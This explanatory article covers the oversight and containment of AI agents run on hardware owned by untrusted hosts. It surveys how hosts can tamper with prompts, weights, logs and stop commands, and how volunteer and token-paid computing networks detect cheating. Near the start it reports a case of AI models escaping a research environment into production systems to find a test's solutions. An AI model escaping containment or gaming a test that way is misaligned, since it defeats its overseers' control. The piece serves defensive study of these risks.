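# Running and overseeing AI agents on hardware owned by untrusted third parties

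## What does a host control when an agent runs on its machine?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human input between steps. It often runs on a machine that belongs to someone other than the person it works for. Companies rent computers from cloud firms, scientists borrow them from volunteers, and some networks pay strangers in cryptocurrency to use theirs. The *customer* is the party that sends the agent out, sets its task and is responsible for what it does. The *host* is the party that owns or physically controls the machine.

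A customer normally wants oversight of its agent, meaning being able to see what the agent does and correct or stop it. It also wants containment, meaning limits imposed from outside the agent on what it can reach or change.

Ordinary containment protects a machine from the program that runs on it. The operator puts the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with its own files and little or no network access. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) illustrates the need for containment with a case from July 2026, when OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models and datasets, in search of the solutions to a test. When the host is untrusted, the program needs protection from the machine's owner. A sandbox offers none, because the owner sets it up and is not confined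 by it. The customer still wants the agent contained as well, but the untrusted host is the party best placed to do that.

### An agent that maintains a software project

Suppose a small company sells accounting software and runs an agent on a rented machine to maintain it. The agent reads bug reports, changes the code, runs the tests and submits the result to the project's repository, the shared online store where the code is kept. To do this it needs its model weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained language model), a prompt with instructions, some private files, and a login for the repository. It logs what it does, and the company can send it a stop command.

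If nothing prevents it, the host can get at all of these. A running program has to hold its weights, text and passwords in memory in a form it can use. The operating system manages that memory, and whoever administers the machine controls the operating system. Encrypting the disk and the network connection helps only until the program needs the data. (Some processors have a feature, the trusted execution environment, that tries to break this chain. An ordinary machine has no such barrier.)

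The host can copy the model's weights. This does the company no harm if anyone can already download the model. But if the company has further trained the model on its own code, a single copy is enough for the company to lose exclusive control of that model, and no later order can undo the loss. The host can also replace the weights with those of a smaller model that is cheaper to run, or with a version that somebody has retrained to behave differently.

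The prompt is even easier to tamper with, since it is only text. The host can read it and add lines that the model can't reliably tell from the ones the company wrote. The host can also copy the private files and give the agent altered versions. Everything the agent learns about the world, including test results, web pages and the time of day, reaches it through hardware and software that the host controls. The host can also return the agent to an earlier saved state, run it again with different inputs, and pass on only the run it prefers.

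The login gives the host the most reach beyond the machine. A host that copies it can submit code to the repository under the agent's name from any computer, even after the rental ends, until the company cancels the login. The repository can't distinguish the host's submissions from the agent's, and anything added to the code reaches everyone who installs the accounting software.

The host can delete or edit log entries, withhold the latest ones, or write the whole log itself. It can also block the stop command, which travels over its network connection. Or it can deliver the command to one copy of the agent, truthfully report that this copy has stopped, and keep another running. The company therefore cannot be sure that the agent has stopped. The host can always stop the agent by switching off the machine.

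Some customers keep the agent's tools and logins on their own computers and send only the text to a host that runs the model. That host never holds the repository login unless the login appears in the text, but it writes the replies the agent acts on. Nanos and colleagues point out that an agent set to act without asking for approval will run a command or installation script that arrives in a tampered reply. Whoever controls the model's output can then run code on the customer's machine.

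### What the customer stands to lose

The host's powers over the machine threaten five guarantees. *Integrity* means that the agreed program ran, unaltered, on the agreed inputs. *Confidentiality* means that the host cannot read the agent's weights, data or keys. *Availability* means that the agent runs when the customer has paid for it to run. A *truthful record* is a log that matches what the agent did, with nothing missing or out of order. The *power to stop* means that a stop command takes effect on every copy of the agent.

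It is useful to distinguish these properties because a host can violate one without violating the others. A host that copies all the private files but otherwise runs the maintenance agent perfectly has violated only confidentiality. The code it returns is correct and the log is accurate, so inspecting them won't reveal the theft. A host that substitutes a cheaper model may never read the files, but this breach can show in the quality of the work.

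Protecting one guarantee can also weaken another. Availability is the easiest of the five to protect, since a company that fears one host will switch off can hire a second. Running the same job on several hosts and comparing the results, as volunteer-computing projects have long done, helps with integrity too. But each extra host is another party with a copy of the private files and the login.

Nearly every attempt to supply these guarantees uses three tools from cryptography. A *hash* function turns any file into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same string. A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A *commitment* is a short published value, often a hash of some data together with a random number, that binds its author to the data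 without revealing it.

Hashes, signatures and commitments cannot force a host to be honest about its own machine. The accounting company knows the hash of the weights it sent out, but on an ordinary machine it relies on the host to report the hash of the weights in use. A host that has swapped the file can report the old hash. A valid signature on a log entry shows that someone with the key signed it, not that the entry is true, so a host that can read the agent's keys where they are stored can sign false entries. A commitment prevents the host from changing a claim later, but the host can commit to a false claim at the start.

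### Four kinds of host

How much of this a customer should worry about depends on who the host is and what it wants.

A careless host has no particular aim, but it may run old software, misconfigure its network, or own a machine whose memory occasionally corrupts a number. It does not lie, so questions and inspections work on it. If asked which software version it runs, for example, it will answer correctly if it knows. Its errors are mostly accidents, and two careless hosts are unlikely to make the same one, so comparing their results will usually expose an error. Carelessness also lets in other people, who may be dishonest and skilled.

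A host that cuts costs lies only where lying saves money. It might run a smaller model than the one it sold, skip part of the work, or rent out one graphics processor as though it were two, but it has no interest in the accounting company's files. A single skimped job saves almost nothing, so the host has to cheat often, which makes it easy to catch by sampling. If the customer checks one job in twenty at random, and the check always detects cheating, a host that skimps on 100 jobs escapes with probability 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. A host that understands these odds will stay honest if the penalty outweighs the saving.

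The same sampling check is much weaker against a host that seeks to harm this customer. Such a host needs to tamper only once, with the one code change that matters, and it escapes detection 95 percent of the time. Penalties may not deter it, because it may value the result far more than its deposit or its reputation, which it can spend months building with flawless work. If it only wants to read the files, it will return every job correctly, and sampling will find nothing even if it covers 100 percent of jobs.

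A host may be honest, competent and well disposed to the customer but still be legally compelled to act against the customer's interests. A court or government agency may order it to copy the files, preserve the agent's memory, switch the agent off or keep it running, and perhaps to keep the order secret. The checks a customer makes before signing a contract (references, audits, the firm's record) don't address this risk, because they assess the host's character. Spreading the work over several firms may not help either if one authority can give orders to all of them. It does help if the host cannot read the agent's memory, because then it cannot hand over the contents even when ordered to.

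The customer usually cannot tell which of the four it is dealing with, and this can change overnight if the host gets a new owner, has a bad financial quarter or is hacked.

### Who supplies the machines in 2026

Volunteers have been supplying hardware the longest. Since the mid-1990s, people have lent research projects the idle time of their home computers. The most widely used software for this, BOINC, was released by the University of California, Berkeley, in 2002. In August 2026 it had about 25,000 active participants with some 131,000 computers. These computers run scientific calculations, from protein structures to pulsar searches, rather than AI agents, but the project leaders have the longest experience of accepting results from people who are effectively anonymous and unaccountable.

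Other owners of idle machines rent them out for money. The Utah company Salad lists more than 60,000 consumer graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) as active on its network each day, according to *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, a September 2026 article in Tom's Hardware. Two newer firms, Far Labs in Abu Dhabi and Evolving Edge in Austin, are building similar marketplaces for smaller open models. Far Labs splits a model across several people's machines. Tom's Hardware reports that both firms run AI jobs in a sandbox, with encrypted communication, to keep malicious code away from the PC owner's files. The sandbox is ordinary containment that protects the owner from the customer's program, and the encryption keeps outsiders from reading traffic in transit, but neither addresses what the owner could do to the customer's job.

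Darkbloom, a network of privately owned Macs, aims to keep the machines' owners from seeing customers' prompts. Its *A new topology for private inference* includes the heading "Sensitive information shouldn't run on untrusted hardware". The company says it encrypts requests before they leave the customer's device and blocks the software routes through which a Mac's owner could observe the running model, so the owner gets no usable view of the prompt. This is the vendor's own description, and it covers software, but the owner also has physical access to the machine.

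Hosts are poorly paid. In October 2026 Darkbloom warned its members to expect lower earnings, and Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* put earnings on the network at $1.23 a day. Data centres had become cheaper, and Anthropic's price for a million tokens (the word fragments AI firms bill by) had dropped from $2.65 in May to $0.62. Such low pay gives hosts a motive to skimp on the work, though that isn't evidence that any of them do.

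Several networks pay hosts in crypto tokens that trade on exchanges. Some are permissionless, meaning that any machine may join without an operator's approval. Gensyn concentrates on training models and on ways to verify that training, and io.net rents out clusters for training. Render began with creative work such as graphics and now also runs AI models, while Akash hosts packaged software of any kind. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain* lists a market value of $3.4 billion for the token of Bittensor, a network that pays for AI work, and $900 million for Render's. It puts all AI and computing tokens together at 1 to 2 percent of the crypto market. A token's market value can have little to do with how much computing anyone buys, so revenue is a better guide. *AI Compute Demand Is Outpacing Supply, And Crypto Networks Are Stepping In*, an article on a crypto news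 site, gives an estimate of $200 million a year in revenue for the whole sector in early 2026.

The GPU clouds, which people in the industry call neoclouds, are much bigger. They rent out GPUs and not much else, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer hundreds of services. TechInsights' *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* describes them as either young start-ups or cryptocurrency miners that are changing business. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts their revenue at $9 billion for the last quarter of 2025 and more than $25 billion for that year. At that quarter's pace, they earn very roughly 180 times what the token-paid networks do. They are still small beside the cloud market as a whole, which Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) measured at $143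 billion for the second quarter of 2026. A few neoclouds, CoreWeave above all, have become large companies, but many others are small.

One party can also own a machine while another has physical control of it. The company SPAN plans to place computing units at private homes. Each contains 16 Nvidia GPUs, four central processors and three terabytes of memory, according to Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?* Mahadev Satyanarayanan, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that a modest-sized language model could run on one. A customer whose agent ran there would have to consider two hosts, the firm that owns the unit and the household with physical access to it.

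### How well small GPU clouds guard their customers

There is some direct evidence of carelessness at the neoclouds. Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a commercial analyst that sells research on the chip and data-centre industry and publishes ratings of GPU clouds. Between April and July 2026 they tested 32 clusters at 25 providers extensively and many others more lightly. They worked as a paying customer would, from inside machines that the providers had given them. They found many weaknesses, though they looked only for ones that were already public, some for more than three years.

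The worst case was a provider whose customers shared the software that manages the machines. Much of the cluster's software was more than two years out of date. The testers found three possible ways for one customer to run code on another's machines, and within an afternoon they got one working against a second account of their own. Another customer on the cluster was a well-known firm that sells access to open models, so anyone who sent an agent's traffic to that firm exposed it to every other customer there.

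At another provider, a key behind the monitoring dashboard gave access to the logs and usage figures of all the provider's customers, including banks, telephone companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. At two more, faulty network settings made other customers' machines visible, exposing 532 names and endpoints at one provider and 80 machines at the other. On several platforms, the testers broke out of the container, the software meant to isolate a customer's program from the rest of the machine. They were still inside a virtual machine surrounding the container, and they did not try to break out of it.

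The integrity of a GPU server can depend on its network card, which in many servers is a small computer with its own operating system. Wiping the server between customers does not wipe the card, so if one customer tampers with it, the changes could remain when the next customer uses the server. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers for this, and found at least one server where the customer could access the card.

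These findings are individual cases and don't show how common such flaws are. The providers chose to take part and knew that testers were coming, which if anything should have made the results look better, although one firm blamed a missing security setting on the rush to get the machines ready. A company that rates cloud providers also benefits from alarming headlines. Still, the flaws were specific enough for the providers to act on, and within a 90-day deadline each provider either confirmed a fix in writing or had the testers verify it. One provider's marketing team, however, asked twice for the sentence about a finding from the year before to be removed.

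The survey shows that careless providers can let other customers use the host's powers, though it has no evidence of a provider cheating or spying on its customers. Even if the accounting company in the example picked an honest cloud firm, its prompt, files and login may be within reach of whoever rents the next machine. Providers also hold some of these powers as a normal part of their business. One confirmed that a single key of its own opens every machine in the cluster with full administrator rights.

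The leading AI labs also rent from neoclouds, but on different terms. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent "bare metal" (whole physical machines with no other customers on them), require that no part of the system trust another by default, and generally limit the cloud firm's staff to read-only access. Small customers rarely have the bargaining power to ask for this. Even for a lab, these terms address the risks from other customers and the provider's administrators, but the machines stay in the provider's building.

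## How do volunteer-computing projects catch wrong results?

Volunteer-computing projects don't know who their volunteers are, have no contracts with them and can't inspect their machines. BOINC, the software most of these projects use, therefore treats everything outside the project's own servers as unreliable and possibly hostile. The project checks the results volunteers send back rather than trying to stop them from tampering with a job.

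*BOINC* (Anderson, 2018) describes the procedure. The project's server sends copies of a job to two unrelated computers. Each computer downloads the program and the input files, runs the job and uploads its output. A program on the server, the validator, then compares the two outputs. If they agree, the server accepts them as correct. If they differ, the server sends a copy to a third computer, and continues sending copies until it has the required number of matching outputs, called the *quorum*, or reaches a limit on copies. Only volunteers whose results pass the comparison receive credit, a score that counts towards public rankings.

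Some volunteers fake work even when the only reward is a place in a ranking. SETI@home, which searched radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial technology, published leader boards, and some volunteers bought powerful computers with several GPUs to run it. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, name three causes of wrong results: hardware that owners had run too fast or too hot, bugs in particular versions of the program, and volunteers who hacked the software to claim credit for jobs they had not done. They do not report how many volunteers cheated. Tokens that trade for money are a stronger temptation to cheat than a ranking.

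The validator checks only the output. If a project publishes its source code, BOINC lets volunteers run their own builds of the program, and SETI@home adopted many of the faster versions that volunteers wrote. A match therefore shows that the output is what an honest host would have produced, provided that at least one of the matching hosts was honest, but it doesn't guarantee that the hosts ran the original program. A research project needs only correct output, while the accounting company must also protect its files and login.

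Some jobs can be checked with less computation than running them twice. In a physical simulation, for example, the project can test whether the total energy stayed constant and whether the final state is stable. The accounting company could run its software's tests on each change the agent submits. It would have to run them on its own computers, because a host can report false results.

Einstein@Home, which searches for rapidly spinning neutron stars in data from gravitational-wave detectors and telescopes, has published figures on how well replication works. *The Einstein@Home search for periodic gravitational waves in LIGO S4 data* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2008) describes a search of 6.7 million jobs, each taking roughly eight hours, that ran on about 100,000 volunteered computers. Every job needed matching results from three different volunteers. The researchers later found that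 a result that finished without an error message had a 0.36 percent chance of being wrong. The errors were typically unique and irreproducible, so wrong results rarely matched each other. Abbott and colleagues consider it highly improbable that the validator accepted even one wrong result.

A rough calculation supports them. If 0.36 percent of results were wrong, errors were independent and, pessimistically, all wrong results were identical, three wrong results would reach the quorum before three right ones in only about three of the 6.7 million jobs. With a quorum of two, wrong results would be accepted in about 260 jobs. Einstein@Home reduced its quorum from three to two after its first year, which saved a third of the computing.

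### Why honest computers disagree

Two honest computers can return slightly different numbers for the same job. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of the operations matters. On a machine that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But if the machine adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,001. Processors and mathematical libraries differ in details like this order, and the differences build up over a long calculation. (Language models' outputs vary between machines for the same reason.) A validator that required identical files would reject a lot of honest work.

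One remedy is to accept results that nearly match. SETI@home required two reported frequencies to agree within 0.1 hertz, and values such as signal power to agree within 1 percent. Each Einstein@Home result was a list of the 13,000 strongest candidate signals. The project's validator checked that corresponding candidates lay at the same point of the search grid and that their strengths agreed within 1 percent. Rounding can push a weak candidate onto or off the list, so the validator ignored unmatched candidates whose strength was within 1 percent of the weakest one listed.

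Tolerances only work if small differences stay small. In many physical simulations, they grow until two correct runs end in visibly different states. For these, BOINC offers *homogeneous redundancy*. The server sorts computers into classes whose members compute identical results for that program. After sending the first copy of a job, it sends further copies only to computers in the same class. The coarser of BOINC's two standard schemes sorts by operating system and processor maker, and the finer one also sorts by processor model. A project can also require all copies of a job to run on the same version of the program, because the CPU and GPU versions may give valid results that can't be usefully compared.

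Both remedies give up some protection. A tolerance lets through wrong values that are close to the true ones. Matching by hardware leaves fewer hosts to choose from, and a flaw shared by a whole class of hardware can produce the same error in both copies.

Neither remedy works very well for the maintenance agent. Two honest runs may correctly fix the same bug with different code, and comparing them within a numerical tolerance can't show whether the two versions do the same thing.

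### Checking trusted hosts less often

Replication in its original form, which runs every job twice, halved SETI@home's effective computing power. BOINC reduces this loss with *adaptive replication*, which uses a host's record to decide how often to check it.

As Anderson describes the rule, the server counts the consecutive jobs, *N*, that replication has validated for each pair of a host and a program version. Once *N* exceeds a threshold, the server replicates only some of that pair's jobs, with a probability that goes to zero as *N* increases. The server counts each version separately because some computers are reliable on their ordinary processor but not on their GPU.

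Basic replication divides a project's capacity by at least two, and Anderson writes that the adaptive rule brings this factor close to one. At SETI@home, the overhead did fall to a few percent. A trusted computer still received some replicated jobs at random, and if it failed one of these checks, it lost its trusted status until it had returned a number of valid results.

Einstein@Home refused to accept single results, even from reliable hosts. In *Quorum of one*, a thread on the project's forum, a volunteer asked why it did not follow another project that had started doing this. A reply signed "BM", written from the project's side, gave several reasons. The scientific collaboration behind the gravitational-wave search had discussed the idea at least twice and voted strongly against it each time. The search for radio pulsars relied heavily on GPUs, and its rate of invalid results was 20 times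 that of the other searches. Its results also directly determined where telescopes would look again, so they had to be more dependable. The program for a third search was still too new for the project to trust its results without comparing them with another host's.

All of these reasons concern faulty machines and the consequences of a mistake, not cheating. So even when hosts are merely careless, whether a project can safely check less depends on what it will do with a wrong result.

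### Answers that a host can guess

Comparing results can catch wrong answers, but not a host that guesses correctly without doing the calculation. Anderson's example is a test of whether a number is prime. Only about one in 2.3 million numbers with a million digits is prime, so a host that always replies "not prime" without calculating anything will almost always agree with the honest hosts and collect credit for work it did not do. If the number is prime and both copies of the job go to hosts that guess this way, they will agree on the wrong answer and the project will miss a prime it exists to find.

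Anderson's remedy is to have the program return extra output that depends on intermediate results of the calculation. A host can't guess these values, so its output will fail the comparison unless it has done the calculation.

Agents can have jobs of this kind too. If the accounting company asks an agent to review code changes for security flaws, and nearly all changes are harmless, then "no flaw found" is nearly always the right answer. Several hosts that return it without running the model will agree with each other. Anderson's remedy is harder to apply here, because hosts that do run the model may reach the same conclusion through different steps and so have no intermediate values in common.

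### Spot checks and credibility

A project can also avoid most replication by checking a random sample of results. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* compares this with voting. In his model, a fraction *f* of hosts are saboteurs, and each falsifies a share *s* of its jobs at random. The error rate is the share of finally accepted results that are wrong.

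With voting, the project waits for *m* matching results. The error rate is then roughly (*cf*)^*m*, where *c* lies between 1.7 and 4. This rate shrinks exponentially as *m* grows, so voting works well when saboteurs are few. When they are many, the project needs a large *m* for even a modest improvement. Voting also always requires the project to do every job at least twice.

With spot checks, the project tests each result with probability *q*. When it catches a host, it throws out everything that host has submitted, redoes the work and, if it can, blacklists the host. This slows the computation by a factor of only 1/(1 − *q*), so checking 5 percent of the jobs costs about 5 percent more time. Saboteurs who cheat often do not last long, and those who cheat rarely do little damage. Sarmenta shows that even at the worst rate between these extremes, the average error rate stays below roughly

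*f* / (1 − *f*) × 1 / (*qne*),

where *n* is the number of jobs per host and *e* is about 2.718. If a fifth of the hosts are saboteurs and each host receives 500 jobs, of which the project checks 5 percent, the bound is about 0.4 percent.

This assumes that a blacklisted host stays out. If it can return under a new name, the bound becomes roughly *f*/(*ql*), where *l* is the number of jobs the saboteur does under each name. With 100 jobs per name and the other numbers unchanged, the bound is about 4 percent. Spot checks also work only if the saboteur cannot tell a check from an ordinary job. A host that recognises the checks can answer them honestly and cheat on everything else.

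Sarmenta then combines voting and spot checks in a scheme he calls credibility-based fault tolerance. The server estimates each result's *credibility*, the probability that it is correct, from how many hosts agree on it and how many spot checks those hosts have passed. The server keeps sending the job to more hosts until the credibility reaches a chosen threshold, so it repeats work only for results still in doubt. The average error rate then cannot exceed one minus the threshold.

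Sarmenta simulated the credibility scheme with 200 hosts, a fifth of them dishonest, working through ten batches of 10,000 jobs. To get down to one wrong result in a million, the scheme needed about three times as much computing as a system without checks. He extrapolated that majority voting alone would have needed more than 32 times as much.

Real hosts behave less regularly than the simulated ones. *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* (Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues, 2009) cites measurements by Kondo and colleagues of input and output errors on volunteered machines. About 35 percent of the hosts returned at least one error, and the worst tenth of those hosts produced more than 70 percent of all errors. A host's error rate tended to change over time, which makes any method that predicts a host's behaviour from its record less reliable. Blacklisting every host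 that had made an error could reduce a project's throughput by as much as 40 percent, because most of those hosts usually returned good results.

### Hosts that work together

Hosts that fail independently seldom return the same wrong answer, but hosts that cooperate can do so on purpose. If one party controls a tenth of the machines and the server assigns jobs at random, that party will receive both copies of about 1 percent of jobs. The validator will accept a false result for any of these jobs if the party returns it twice. A party that controls half of the machines will receive both copies of about 25 percent of jobs.

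BOINC's rule that copies go to different owners is meant to prevent this, but the server identifies owners only by their accounts, and the people behind them are anonymous. One person can open many accounts and pose as many independent participants, which is known as a *Sybil attack*. The server can then follow the rule and still send all the copies to one person. Silaghi and colleagues add that an attacker could also use a virus to gain control of many volunteers' machines, in which case the accounts really would belong to different people.

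Silaghi and colleagues conclude that simple majority voting cannot stop hosts that collude. In their model, an independent saboteur succeeds only when other hosts on the same job happen to be wrong too. Colluding saboteurs contact each other first and cheat only when they are sure to win the vote. Otherwise, they return correct results and build up a good record.

One defense against collusion is to delay the decision. The server sends each job to three hosts and waits until every host has taken part in about 30 votes. It then uses the record of who outvoted whom to identify hosts that often lose, which are mostly independent saboteurs or faulty machines. If a host outside that group has lost a vote, the server treats the two winners as possible colluders and sends the job to up to two more hosts with good records. In simulations, typically with 1,000 hosts, this method reduced the error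 rate at least tenfold compared with simple voting, and it used fewer than four copies per job for most mixtures of hosts. It did worst when 40 percent of the hosts colluded but rarely cheated, and in that case about one in 1,000 accepted results was wrong.

Silaghi and colleagues state that their method needs a majority of honest hosts. They also assume that the saboteurs don't know how the server looks for them. Colluders who cheated only when they held all three votes on a job would create no disagreement for the server to analyse. With 40 percent of the hosts, they would hold all three votes in 6.4 percent of the jobs. The researchers think this case is unlikely, but they have no solution to it.

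Voting is also slow. A project like Einstein@Home would need one to two weeks to gather enough votes. An astronomer can wait that long, but the accounting company may want to release a bug fix the same day.

In *Self-Adapting Reliability in Distributed Software Systems*, Brun, Bang and colleagues make the harsher assumption that dishonest hosts may collude, behave well for as long as they like before attacking at the worst moment, and all return the same wrong answer. Identical wrong answers make voting as hard as possible because the wrong votes never split. Since a good record doesn't show that a host is honest, their method, *iterative redundancy*, ignores hosts' records. The server first sends out just enough copies of a job to give one answer a chosen lead, *d*, if all the results agree. If some disagree, it sends more copies until one answer is ahead of the other by *d* votes.

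Iterative redundancy concentrates extra runs on tasks where hosts disagree. Suppose that hosts answer correctly 70 percent of the time and the project wants 97 percent reliability. Fixed voting achieves this by running each task on 19 hosts. If the server stops as soon as one answer has ten votes, the average falls to 14.2 runs per task. Iterative redundancy needs an average of only 9.4, but it takes longer because the server has to wait for each round of answers before determining whether more runs are needed. In simulations, a task took between 1.4 and 2.8 times as long as with fixed voting.

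This method also needs an honest majority. If each host is right with probability *r* and an answer needs a lead of *d* votes to be accepted, the accepted answer is right with probability *r*^*d* / (*r*^*d* + (1 − *r*)^*d*), and the average number of runs is roughly *d*/(2*r* − 1). As *r* falls towards one half, this estimate grows without limit. Below one half, more voting makes the accepted answer less likely to be right. With *r* at 0.4 and a lead of four, the right answer wins only about 16 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single host chosen at random.

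Most of the machines that vote must be honest, and having mostly honest volunteers doesn't guarantee this. If accounts are free, one person with enough computers may be able to outnumber all the honest volunteers. Brun and colleagues also note that a project concerned about privacy may want a hard limit on how many hosts receive a job, which iterative redundancy can't guarantee. The accounting company would share this concern.

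### When a host cheats only once

If a host falsifies 10 percent of its jobs and the project checks 5 percent at random, with checks that always recognise a false result, the project has about a 92 percent chance of catching the host within 500 jobs. The probability that a given job is both false and checked is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the probability that the host gets through 500 jobs undetected is 0.995^500, or about 8 percent.

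On average, the first detection comes after 200 jobs, about 20 of which returned false results. A research project can tolerate this because it can discard everything the host has sent and rerun those jobs.

The chance of catching a host that falsifies a single job equals the share of jobs the project checks. If the project checks 5 percent of jobs, the host escapes 95 percent of the time, whether that job is one of 500 or one of 50,000. To catch the host with 99 percent probability, the project would have to check 99 percent of jobs.

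Methods that reward a good record make it even easier to falsify a single result. Under adaptive replication, the probability of a check approaches zero as the count *N* rises, so a host that has worked honestly for a year faces almost no checks on the day it cheats. Silaghi and colleagues raise the same objection to credibility schemes, and Brun and colleagues warn that malicious hosts can earn credibility in order to misuse it. Sarmenta's guarantee doesn't prevent this either, because it limits only the average error rate, and one wrong result in a million satisfies that limit no matter which result is wrong.

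Scientific projects can usually accept this because their conclusions rarely depend on a single result. Einstein@Home divided its data into 17 segments and looked for candidates that appeared in many of them. One falsified job could at most add or hide a candidate in one segment.

The accounting company has no such protection, because a single flawed code change can do the damage. To stop a host that wants to do harm only once, the company has to check every change before it takes effect. If it checks by replication, it pays for at least two runs of everything, and the check can still fail if the hosts work together. The company can also check only what it can hold back, and some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, take effect immediately and cannot be undone.

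## How have hosts cheated when they are paid in tokens?

A volunteer who fakes work for BOINC gains a better place in a ranking, but a host on a token-paid network gains tokens it can sell. It can multiply the gain by adding machines or accounts. Some of these networks also create new tokens on a schedule and divide them among participants, so a host can earn money even when no customer uses its machine. Such a host can cheat just by falsifying its measured contribution, without sending anyone a false answer.

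Gonka, a network for running and training AI models, pays hosts in tokens. According to Gonka's *FAQ*, the network mints a fixed number of tokens each epoch (about a day) and divides them in proportion to each host's "weight". To measure weight, Gonka has all hosts run an AI model with randomised layers at the same time and compares how much work they complete. Because the total is fixed, any tokens a host gains by overstating its computing power come out of the honest hosts' share.

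### Fake GPUs on io.net

The network io.net rents out clusters of GPUs that their owners have connected to it. In March 2024, before launching its token, it started a rewards programme for these suppliers. They expected an airdrop, a free distribution of tokens to early participants, and a supplier with more GPUs could hope for more tokens.

The number of connected GPUs then rose steeply. In a post-mortem published on 28 April, chief executive Ahmad Shadid wrote that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect some ten days earlier. He called what followed a "multi-day game of cat and mouse", according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. CryptoRank reports that the attackers imitated the signals a genuine GPU sends to show it is available. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*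 adds that people were selling virtual GPUs for this purpose, and that a leak of user IDs had let someone display fake machines on io.net's public list.

Outsiders had also noticed that io.net's GPU counts disagreed. On 27 April Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceutical executive, posted four different figures, which Chainspot reproduces. The network offered 7,648 GPUs when Shkreli tried to rent some, and a hand count of the public list gave 11,107. The other two figures were 69,415, which never seemed to change, and 564,306, for which Shkreli could find no support. The Block reported that when someone else posted that Shkreli might soon launch a competing product, an io.net executive replied that the company was "collateral damage in a personal situation".

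Io.net's own account came close to the hand count. The company had tested the machines and declared 120,000 verified, but Shadid conceded that cheats had inflated this number too. In its post-mortem, the company counted about 12,000 GPUs that were real, active and able to work in a cluster. If that is right, about 2 percent of the largest advertised figure was real, and nine out of ten machines that passed the company's test should have failed.

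The count of 12,000 may leave out some genuine machines, because a security update disconnected suppliers who had not restarted their software. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* reports that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 and that some of those lost were legitimate suppliers. No outside auditor established how many machines were genuine, and the figure of 1.8 million comes only from the company.

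The fake GPUs competed with honest suppliers for rewards and made the network look far larger than it was, but none of these reports describes a customer paying for one. The fakes could go unnoticed because customers used so little of the capacity. An executive said at the time that the network served tens of thousands of compute hours a month. If these were GPU-hours, 12,000 GPUs could have supplied about 8.6 million a month, so customers used roughly 1 percent at most.

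Io.net now displays separate counts of connected and verified machines, and it tests each machine every hour. The machine has to find a number that produces a required pattern, which takes a lot of computation but is easy to check, and show that it has the memory its owner claims. The test can take up to 15 minutes. A machine that fails can lose its rewards and its eligibility for hire, although io.net acknowledges a slight chance that a correctly configured one will fail. Passing shows that hardware with enough speed and memory responded to that hour's test, but not what the machine does with a customer's job afterwards.

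### Proving that a GPU is real and distinct

Other networks and researchers have tried to tie the test more closely to a particular piece of hardware. Chutes, a service that runs AI models on GPUs supplied by anonymous hosts in the Bittensor network, developed a library called GraVal to do this. According to Chutes, the GPU performs a chain of matrix multiplications that depends partly on information about the device, then returns samples of the results. The time this takes indicates the GPU's speed, and the size of the matrices shows how much memory it has. Chutes keeps part of the software secret and gives no figures on how many false claims the test caught.

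Boniardi, Bishop and Haire (2025), in *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks*, suggest recording how a GPU's memory use and workload vary during a job and comparing the pattern with that of an honest run. All three work for Lilypad, another network of this kind. The readings come from a monitoring program on the host's machine, so they are reliable only if that machine can be trusted.

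Physical differences between chips are harder to imitate than a reported model name. Manufacturing leaves small variations even among chips of the same model, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) uses them to identify individual chips. Its program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they get there. The order differs between chips but stays similar when the same chip repeats the race. The verifier sends a new number each time that changes the conditions of the race, so a host can't replay an old result.

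Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the test ten times on each with two different starting numbers. They stored eight of the ten runs as a reference and tried to match the remaining two to the right GPU. A single run identified the GPU 98.8 percent of the time, and when they used the better match of two runs, they made no mistakes. But they haven't shown that the method works with thousands of chips, or after a chip has aged, moved or changed temperature. They also haven't shown that nobody can compute the right answer without the chip. They intend the manufacturer to record each fingerprint before selling the chip, but a permissionless network has no access to a GPU until a stranger connects it.

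*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) presents a program for a customer who has rented a GPU and distrusts the provider. The program maps how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory. On one card under full load, this map barely changed over six hours. The map also reveals the type of chip. A B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and reaching across the join takes about 30 extra clock cycles, while an older V100 shows no such division. The program distinguished two cards perfectly, but they were different models, so this is weaker evidence than Tee and Happel's that two cards of the same model can be told apart.

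The same study checks where the machine is. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the machine is near whoever sent the question. Measurements from 168 internet probes placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its advertised data centre and ruled out 11 false locations. The host can still refuse to run the test, and Alpay and Alpay say their guarantee is not tamper-proof.

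Even a perfect test of this kind would not protect the accounting company's files, because the owner of a genuine, unique H200 in the promised city can read them as easily as the owner of a fake one could. In 2026 Chutes finished moving its whole platform to trusted execution environments, the processor feature intended to prevent the owner from reading that data. The company says that, because of the move, it also no longer needs its own GPUs to check its hosts.

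### How Bittensor scores its hosts

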